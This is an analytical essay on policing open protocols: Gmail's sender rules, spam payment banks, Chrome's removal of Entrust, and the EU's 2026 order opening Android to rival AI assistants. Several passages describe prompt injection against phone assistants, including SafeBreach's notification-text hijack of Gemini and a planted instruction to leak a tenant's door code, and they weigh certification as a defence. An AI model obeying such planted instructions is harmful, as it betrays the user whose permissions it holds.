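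Gmail's penalties depend on which rule a sender breaks. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail may delay mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, reject it, or put it in the spam folder. A sender that doesn't offer one-click unsubscribing, or that gets too many spam reports, loses Google's help with delivery problems. Gmail has enforced the rules more strictly since November 2025. But it accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so a firm can comply fully without asking anyone to reject forgeries of its mail.

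Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's findings that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion in 2024, and that the number of bulk senders following good practice rose by 50%. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication records in the first sixty days of that year. The company sells email authentication, so it has an interest in these figures, but a change that large in two months is hard to explain without the rules.

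The effect on spam is less clear. Gmail blocks 15 billion messages a day, so the 265 billion equals about 18 days of blocking, and spammers can publish SPF records too. Google also said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of one holiday season than a year earlier, but it credited its new security features in general, so the sender rules may have been only part of the cause.

Most of the rules don't apply to small mail servers, but since 2022 Google has required some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. A sender that reaches the bulk threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A housing charity that emails 5,000 tenants about one rent increase would have to follow the bulk rules from then on, and 15 tenants marking that email as spam could bring the mailing to the 0.3% limit. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email services, 36.9% of respondents were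 unfamiliar with the requirements, although low-volume senders often had little to change.

A small server that Gmail rejects has no alternative, because it can't choose its recipients' mail provider. It may get little help, since Google reserves support for bulk senders that meet every rule. Google's headline results don't include the number of legitimate messages it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how heavy this burden is.

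### The banks behind the spam

None of this stops a spammer who sells pills from his own, properly authenticated domain. Levchenko and colleagues asked what else such a spammer needs and which of those things would be hardest to replace.

The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and kept those that sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. Most belonged to affiliate programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission. They identified 45 programmes and shop brands behind 69,002 domains. They then tried to buy from the shops with prepaid Visa cards, a new one for each order. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 went through. The company that issued the cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank.

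One order shows how spread out the business was. A botnet sent the email, which advertised Viagra. The shop's domain was registered in Russia, its name server was in China, its web server in Brazil and its payment page in Turkey. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a blister pack arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised purchases. Three of them served over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. This estimate assumes that all sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

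| What the spammer needs | Largest provider's share | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Over 10% (Evolva Telecom, Romania) | From about $30 a month, or cheaper on infected computers |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | At least five days, often weeks |

Besides their share, the banks matter because they are hard to replace. Closing NauNet to spammers would have hit two-fifths of the domains, but the spammers could have registered new ones elsewhere almost at once. Few banks knowingly take such customers, and opening an account involves checks by the bank, a payment processor and the card network. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same bank, most of those that had moved went to another bank already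 on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

The card networks already had some influence over these sellers. Every card payment carries a code for the type of goods, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct code for a drug store, even though the sellers were breaking drug and trademark laws in the West. Levchenko and colleagues suggest that the codes were correct because Visa heavily fines banks whose merchants hide risky sales behind a false one.

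The researchers proposed that US card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks they had identified. A modest number of test purchases could update the list of banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. Issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that after the study came out, DnB Nord, the parent of one of the three banks, confirmed it had stopped working with the customer concerned. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before and much spam doesn't sell anything directly. Those are fair doubts, but for spam that does sell something, the banks were best placed to stop it, even though they didn't handle the email.

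### How browsers choose whom to trust

When a tenant opens the heating firm's website, her browser has to check that the server answering belongs to the firm's domain. The site presents a certificate, a file in which an issuer (a certificate authority) has signed a statement that a particular key belongs to that domain. Before signing, the issuer checks that the applicant controls the domain. The browser checks that the signature leads back to an issuer on the browser maker's list of trusted issuers.

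The heating firm could sign its own certificate, but browsers would warn its visitors. Companies that want to issue publicly trusted certificates must therefore be on the lists of approved issuers kept by the main browser and operating system makers, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Any issuer on a list can normally vouch for any domain, so one careless issuer puts every website at risk.

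The CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the minimum rules, according to AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority*. *The Entrust distrust* (Nelson and Rowley, 2024) explains that an issuer that makes a faulty certificate should revoke it and be open about what happened. Each browser maker decides for itself what to do about an issuer that falls short.

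Public logs make the rules easier to enforce. Chrome accepts a new certificate only if it comes with signed timestamps from these logs, which anyone can read and which can't be altered without detection. The heating firm can search the logs for its domain and find certificates it didn't request, and researchers can look for mistakes by an issuer without needing its cooperation.

### The removal of Entrust

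In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established American issuer. According to Keyfactor's *Google's Distrust in Entrust*, Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. The failures included mis-issued certificates and, according to Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024), extremely slow revocations. The coverage does not mention any criminal obtaining a certificate through these lapses. Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec, another large issuer, in 2018 after Google found that it had improperly issued many certificates.

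Google's method spared most websites a sudden failure. *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024) explains that Chrome would judge each certificate by its earliest log timestamp. Entrust certificates logged before the cut-off would keep working until they expired, while later ones would fail. Entrust couldn't have avoided this by backdating a certificate, because the timestamps came from the logs. Google first set the cut-off at the end of October and later moved it to 11 November 2024. Customers had until their next renewal to find another issuer, and competitors such as Sectigo quickly offered to replace Entrust.

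Entrust could still sign certificates, but few public websites could use one that Chrome would flag as unsafe. The Agentic AI Foundation has no comparable penalty for an MCP server that ignores a mandatory rule.

The companies that hold this power have interests of their own. Google also issues certificates, so it was removing a competitor. The published incident reports make a purely commercial motive hard to believe in this case, and anyone could check Google's reasons against them. People who send email to Gmail users don't have that protection, because outsiders can't see why Gmail's filter marked a particular message as spam.

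### Protocols against platforms

Both histories follow roughly the same course. The protocol stayed open, others wrote optional standards for proving identity, and years later a few large receivers began to require them. The receivers had to be large, because if only a minor browser had dropped Entrust, websites could have told visitors to use a different browser.

The spam study fits this pattern less well because the banks were not receiving any mail, and the federal order doesn't fit because the government was instructing its own agencies. Payment companies and governments can therefore police an open protocol, as large receivers can.

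Mike Masnick, the editor of the news site Techdirt, thinks open protocols can manage with much less central control. In *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay on social media published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in August 2019, he argues that when one company moderates everyone's posts, each decision angers somebody. On an open protocol, many companies and charities could offer competing filters, and users could choose, for example, one from a civil liberties group. Offensive speakers could still post but would lose most of their audience. Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited the essay when he announced Bluesky, a project to turn Twitter into such a protocol (Masnick (2019)).

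Email is Masnick's main example. People who dislike Gmail can move to another provider and still write to everyone they know, so Google has a strong reason to treat them well. He concedes that protocols may be too complicated for most users, are hard to fund and change slowly. He would rely mostly on the police to deal with plainly criminal content, as he says happens now.

Moxie Marlinspike, who led the messaging app Signal, had argued the opposite three years earlier. He claimed in a post (moxie0 (2016), in *Reflections*) that federated systems, in which independently run servers exchange messages, can't keep up with centralised ones. Changing a protocol that many parties run means persuading all of them, and he considered email's protocol frozen in the late 1990s. WhatsApp gave over a billion people end-to-end encryption with one software update, while email still lacks it. Optional extensions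 don't help much, because a feature is unreliable until everyone supports it. He added that federated services tend to gather around one big provider anyway. He ran his own mail server, but nearly every message he sent or received seemed to have Gmail at the other end.

*An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* replies that the web is also open and has changed enormously. Web pages once depended on add-ons such as Flash, and Microsoft's browser had over 90% of the market, but open standards and competing browsers replaced both. According to the objection, XMPP, an open chat protocol that Marlinspike criticised, is weak because it lacks paid developers. Browsers have many. This is a good answer to the claim that open systems can't change, but the companies that can pay so many developers also end up making decisions like the one about Entrust.

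The bulk-sender rules also complicate Marlinspike's argument. Millions of domains added records within two months, so a federated system can change fairly quickly when its largest receivers insist. He was right about how concentrated email would be, and that concentration made the change possible. Adding records was also a much smaller change than encrypting everyone's mail.

Masnick's argument works for people who receive mail, but it does little for senders, who can't leave a provider that somebody else chose. His filters also depend on readers wanting protection. A person who asks an agent to do harm wants the result, so letting that person choose filters won't help the victim.

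### Large receivers and agents

Making honest operators identify themselves is the part of this history that applies best to agents. Large shops, banks and the security companies that filter traffic for small websites could require signed requests from any operator above a certain volume. Most honest operators would probably comply, as bulk mailers did. A missing signature would then be good evidence of trouble, just as a failed DMARC check is stronger evidence when nearly all clean mail passes.

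Small firms could benefit without enforcing anything themselves. The heating firm relies on its mail provider to filter spam. If the firm and several rivals used the same company to filter web traffic, that company might notice one operator making false bookings at all of them.

But volume is a poor way to identify harmful agents. Spammers have to send millions of messages because so few people buy, so a threshold of 5,000 a day catches their domains and the complaint rate is informative. The saboteur needs only forty bookings, and an agent attacking a hospital needs to break in only once.

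Some misuse doesn't reach any receiver until it's too late. Someone who writes malware with an open-weight model on a laptop sends no requests that Google, Amazon or a bank could refuse. The first outsider to see the malware may be the victim, perhaps a small company with an old server.

When agents are abused for money, the spam study's method applies better than its findings. An investigator could list what a fraudulent agent depends on and estimate how long each item takes to replace. A new model may take minutes and a new server an hour, but a new merchant account probably still takes days. An agent that runs fake shops is therefore easiest to stop through its bank, whichever model it uses. Payment companies can do much less about extortionists who ask for cryptocurrency.

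## Europe's interoperability orders for AI assistants

Gmail can block senders, and Chrome can block websites. Google has similar power over AI assistants on Android phones, because an assistant can read the screen or work inside other apps only if the operating system allows it. Google has kept most of these functions for its own assistant, Gemini. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share them, which raises the question of who can still block an unsafe assistant.

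### The duty to share and its exception

The order applies Article 6(7) of the DMA, the law that also required Apple to allow other app stores. The article covers gatekeepers, which are companies whose large platforms the Commission has designated. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other companies' services use the same hardware and software features as its own services, free of charge and just as effectively. If Gemini can respond to a spoken phrase while the screen is off, Google must let rival assistants do the same.

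The exception allows "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system, which the gatekeeper has to justify. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains how narrowly the Commission read this in March 2025, when it told Apple how iPhones must work with other companies' connected devices. The Commission held that lawmakers had considered and rejected adding cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusal. It also held that Apple couldn't choose which companies deserved access, because nobody outside Apple can check whether it has good reason to trust a company.

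This matters more for an assistant than for a pair of headphones. An assistant can leak a tenant's messages without affecting how Android works, so on the narrow reading, Google couldn't refuse it for that reason. Only privacy law would apply, probably after the leak.

### From the April draft to the July decision

The Commission opened specification proceedings against Google on 27 January 2026. Such proceedings set out what a gatekeeper has to build, last at most six months and can't end in a fine. Google's competition counsel, Clare Kelly, told Android Authority (2026) that such rules often come from competitors' grievances and would compromise privacy and security.

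The Commission published draft measures on 27 April and asked for comments. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google couldn't restrict who benefited, and any checks on the assistants had to come from neutral third parties and apply only in Google's Play store. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), the economist Fiona Scott Morton read the draft as leaving Google more room, letting it set eligibility criteria so that only responsible providers got access.

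The public knows little about what rival assistant makers asked for. The European Commission said in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* that it would show replies to Google but not publish them. Apple released its reply, which opposed the draft and warned of accidental recording by voice-activated assistants and of risks from letting them read data and act inside apps (Apple, 2026). Apple has an obvious interest, since the same article applies to the iPhone.

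The final decision, adopted on 16 July, covers 11 functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists them and identifies five for which Google may require assistants to qualify first.

| Function | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
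| Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive a continuous stream from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Google's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano that are already on the phone | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run them with the same resources as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |
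| Stored app data | Search data that apps have chosen to share on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without a request from the user | Yes |
| Structured integration | Use actions that other apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Open other apps and tap through them | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings and control media | Yes |

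Google must make nearly all of this available in Android 18, by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time. The draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most functions.

Google has to create a programme that certifies assistants for the five restricted functions. Independent bodies can also certify an assistant, and Google must accept their decisions. Google decides which bodies may certify, on terms that have to be fair. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and open applications on 1 May, and each applicant should get an answer within four weeks. The conditions apply to Gemini too. Users can waive the certificate requirement for a particular assistant on their own phone, and Google may not hide that choice in the developer settings.

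Wolters Kluwer's commentator thinks the programme contradicts the Apple decision, because it again gives a gatekeeper discretion, and does so over the functions that matter most to a competitor. The criteria are also hard to verify. Anyone can test whether a programming interface works as documented, but Google will have to decide what counts as "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The Commission probably treats the two cases differently because it considers agents riskier than connected devices, which is also the explanation the commentator prefers. That seems a good reason for a different rule, although the text of Article 6(7) is the same for both.

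### A repair booked through the heating firm's app

Screen automation is the easiest of these functions to follow. Suppose the heating firm has an Android app but no MCP server, and the tenant uses an assistant from one of Google's rivals.

1. The tenant installs the assistant. Either it has a certificate, or she agrees to let it control other apps without one.
2. She asks it to book a visit for Thursday.
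3. The assistant opens the heating firm's app in a separate virtual window, so she can go on using the phone.
4. Its model reads the window, chooses where to tap or what to type, and reads the result. It repeats this until it reaches the booking page.
5. Before the final tap, it should ask her to confirm.

The heating firm doesn't have to build anything for this, whereas structured integration requires a developer to first offer assistants an action such as "book a visit". The rival can therefore work in thousands of apps whose makers have never heard of it. The tenant can also replace her assistant and keep her phone and apps, much as an operator who uses MCP can replace a model and keep the tools.

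The assistant also reads whatever strangers manage to put on the screen. According to The Hacker News, the security company SafeBreach hijacked Gemini's Android functions by planting instructions in the text of notifications, without a malicious app on the phone. In the repair booking, an attacker might plant a message instructing the assistant to send the tenant's door code to a stranger. The assistant would have her permissions, so Android might not detect anything unusual.

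The assistant itself might be fraudulent. A caller who claims to work for the tenant's bank could persuade her to install a "security assistant" and waive the certificate, which would give the caller software that can open her banking app while she is looking at something else.

The heating firm bears some risk too. If the saboteur made the forty false bookings through a phone assistant, the assistant's taps might look like a customer's in the firm's app. The order lets app developers hide sensitive screens from an assistant. It also allows Google to let them block automation in other parts of their apps, but doesn't require it to.

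### Conditions for access

Four kinds of condition could limit these harms, and the July decision treats them differently.

The user must consent to each function. A narrow permission would let the assistant control the heating firm's app for one booking and then expire, while a broad one would let it control every app until the tenant switched it off. Google can choose a narrow design if it applies the same design to Gemini. The equality rule also raises a problem with sensors, because Google's own services can currently use the microphone and camera with fewer prompts and indicators than other apps. Rivals are now entitled to the same treatment, though Google could also comply by making Gemini prompt users as often as other apps do.

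To certify an assistant, Google may test whether it confirms sensitive or irreversible actions with the user, limits accidental disclosure of data, meets basic standards for app security, and resists attacks that would override what the user wants. Any other test needs the Commission's approval. These tests are sensible, but the developer could later switch to a model that is easier to fool, as with a notarised iPhone app. A certificate that named the model, or required the developer to repeat the tests after changing it, would deal with this.

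The four conditions don't include logging. A record on the phone of which apps the assistant opened and what it pressed would help the tenant dispute a booking she never wanted, and would help investigators after a theft. The record would be sensitive, so it should stay on the phone unless she chose to share it. If the Commission wanted to add one condition before the programme opens, logging would take little work, because Google could build it into Android for every assistant, including Gemini.

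Google may suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause severe and immediate harm, and Google must give that evidence to the Commission and the certification bodies. Accounts differ on whether Google can also revoke certificates. The Hacker News reports that Google can withdraw a certification body's approval but can never revoke the certificates that body has issued to assistants. Wolters Kluwer reads the decision as putting Google in charge of revoking certificates. The final terms, due in May, should settle this.

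If an assistant with 200,000 users starts leaking data and harms one in a thousand of them each day, it will have harmed 200 people if Google suspends it after one day and about 2,000 if Google takes ten. But if Google suspends an assistant that was working properly, 200,000 people lose it, perhaps for the month Google has to answer an appeal, and a customer who switches back to Gemini in the meantime may not return. It would be reasonable to let Google suspend quickly on limited evidence and require an independent decision within days. The Commission's version asks for a lot of evidence at the start and allows a slow appeal, which is worse for both the victims and the competitor.

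### Google's security objections

Google's fullest response is a 5 August post, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, by two of its Android security managers, with twelve outside signatories. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) accept that the final measures improve on the draft but object to three things that remain.

They object to the six functions that need no certificate, above all ambient data. Any app can ask for continuous background access to the microphone, camera and screen, the kind of access spyware makers want. The user still has to consent, and Google can ask the Commission to move a function to the restricted list if it shows good cause. Still, it is hard to see why an assistant needs a certificate to change the screen's brightness but not to listen all day. The Commission's reasoning may explain this, but its published questions and answers don't.

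They also object to the user's right to waive the certificate, which they call a gift to scammers. This seems to be their strongest point. The waiver has no equivalent of the 24-hour wait that Google is introducing for unregistered apps, and the Commission has told Google not to add unnecessary friction. A one-day wait for screen automation alone, or a block on granting the waiver during a phone call, would hinder honest rivals little. Google could try to justify either as strictly necessary, though the same restriction would then have to apply to Gemini if it ever lacked a certificate.

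The third objection is to certification bodies that can admit an assistant without Google's review. Kleidermacher and Liderman want Google and the phone makers to keep the final say on approval, suspension and revocation, because these companies have the data on current threats and answer to users when something goes wrong. They add that technical standards for agents are immature. The European baseline standard for securing AI systems dates from December 2025 and doesn't yet cover risks specific to agents.

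Google has a commercial interest in these objections, but they could still be right, and the outside signatories make them somewhat more credible. However, several of those signatories work for product testing and certification laboratories, such as DEKRA and SGS, which might gain business from stricter certification. The Hacker News also points out that the safeguards were added after Google complained, since the April draft had no restricted functions or certification programme. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, still said in July that the decision removes the vetting that phone makers do today.

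### The appeals, and Apple's refusal to launch

On 29 September Google announced that it had appealed to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court (Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*). The appeals cover the Android order and another issued the same day, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that search the web. Google also asked the court to suspend its obligations until it rules, but a Google spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up* linked that request to the search data, so the Android deadlines appear to stand.

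Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated 2 November, reports that there is no public timetable for a ruling on the suspension. The court took about three months in similar cases, and EU judges have never suspended a duty under the DMA. If Google ignores the order, the Commission can open a separate case and fine the company up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

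MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple left its new Siri AI out of iOS 27 in the EU. Apple says it offered to let other assistants reach the same functions through a "Trusted System Agent", but that regulators wouldn't consider any option that preserved privacy and security. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. Neither account is complete, but Apple's proposal deserves serious consideration. If the agent worked as Apple describes, one piece of system software could apply the same limits to every assistant, although Apple would write those limits. Google launched Gemini on Android first and is dealing with the law afterwards, so Europeans have a powerful assistant on Android phones but not yet on iPhones.

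### Meta's rule for WhatsApp

A similar dispute concerns the messaging app WhatsApp. Its business interface lets a company's software exchange messages with customers, and AI companies used it to offer their assistants inside the app. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. A heating firm could still use an AI agent to answer its own customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT there. Meta's own assistant remained in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had built for businesses.

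The Italian competition authority was already investigating Meta when, in December 2025, it ordered the company to suspend the new terms in Italy while the case continued. The Commission opened its own investigation the same month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. Both authorities relied on the ban on abusing a dominant position in ordinary competition law, not on the DMA. In March Meta said it would let rival chatbots use the interface in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. In November Macfarlanes still described the Commission's investigation as ongoing.

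The fee is an important difference from Android, where access has to be free. A high enough price per message would keep rivals out as effectively as a ban, and a regulator would then have to decide what price is fair. Meta's original rule was also a poor safety measure. It excluded assistants however well they behaved, but allowed business bots even if they sent spam or gave bad advice. If the problem was load, a limit on messages per company would have solved it, and Meta's rivals could have complied.

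### The case for mandated access

Scott Morton argues for the Android order on the grounds that most people carry one phone, and an assistant that can't work properly on it can't reach them, however good it is. She thinks Google is repeating what it did with search, where it paid for default placement on other companies' devices. A US court found in 2024 that these deals had unlawfully protected its monopoly. Because such cases take a decade or more, she would rather prevent a monopoly in AI assistants than try to break one up. She also worries about Apple's agreement to build its new models on Gemini. If both main phone systems direct users to Google's models, an order that covers only Android addresses only part of the problem.

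Her paper is about competition, but the same facts support an argument about safety. The company that controls a device's screen and microphone also decides what agents may do for their users. Google could refuse an assistant that compares prices outside Google's shopping results, or one that declines to share data with Google, and call either refusal a security measure. A duty to treat rival assistants like Gemini makes this much harder. Google can still impose any safeguard it can justify, as long as Gemini follows it too.

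Users also need an alternative when an assistant proves unsafe. When SafeBreach hijacked Gemini through its notifications, Android users could switch off Gemini's functions but couldn't get the same ones from a more careful company. If a phone had several capable assistants, a company that neglected security would risk losing customers. It is uncertain how strong this pressure would be, because most people never hear about such flaws.

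### The case for one accountable company

The SafeBreach incident is also the best argument for a closed system. Google dealt with the flaw on its own servers in November 2025, about seven months before SafeBreach published it, so users presumably didn't have to install anything. If ten companies offered assistants with the same powers, each might have to find and repair its own version of the flaw, and attackers could concentrate on the slowest. When one company makes both the assistant and the operating system, a tenant whose bank account is emptied also knows whom to blame. With an outside assistant certified by an independent body, Google, the developer and the certifier can each blame the others.

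One company can also refuse permission until it understands a new risk, which a regulator with a fixed deadline can't easily do. That is important for a technology this new. But the company applies this caution to its rivals and rarely to itself. The flaw was in Gemini, which Google had given these functions before any standard for agents existed.

One compromise would be to replace Google's security test with a public standard. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing that predates the July decision, proposed opening ordinary app functions to everyone and limiting deep system access to products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The decision has the same two levels, but Google writes the terms. A public standard would bind Google equally and be harder for it to shape in its own favour. It would probably take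 longer to write than the programme that opens in May, and longer to change after a new kind of attack.

### Agents that need no order

AI agents may make such orders unnecessary. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents can translate between data formats and operate interfaces made for people. A dominant company has little reason to publish a programming interface that helps its customers leave, but it has to give them a user interface, which an agent can also use. On this view, interoperability becomes cheap and almost unavoidable.

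Some AI assistants can already operate websites and apps on computers. Perplexity's Comet shops on Amazon by looking at the pages and clicking. MacRumors reports that in November 2026 Google updated Gemini on the Mac so that it can click and type in apps, files and websites in the background. Gemini can therefore do on a Mac roughly what rival assistants can't yet do on Android.

The argument is weaker on phones. An agent can operate any interface it can reach, but the phone's maker controls, through the operating system, whether one app can see or press anything in another. The agent can avoid this restriction by running on a rented server and using a service's website, if the service has one and allows agents to use it. Otherwise, a third-party assistant still needs Google's cooperation or the Commission's order.

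Marro and Torr concede that this kind of interoperability brings new security risks and technical debt, meaning improvised connections that somebody has to maintain later. They want AI researchers to welcome the change and build protections for it. The risks arise when a rival assistant taps through the heating firm's app, and they include instructions planted on the screen and actions that look like the customer's own. But an assistant that gets in by imitating a person needs no certificate, and its developer can change the model without telling anyone. If the heating firm redesigns its booking page, the agent may press the wrong button, and the firm won't know that an agent was there.
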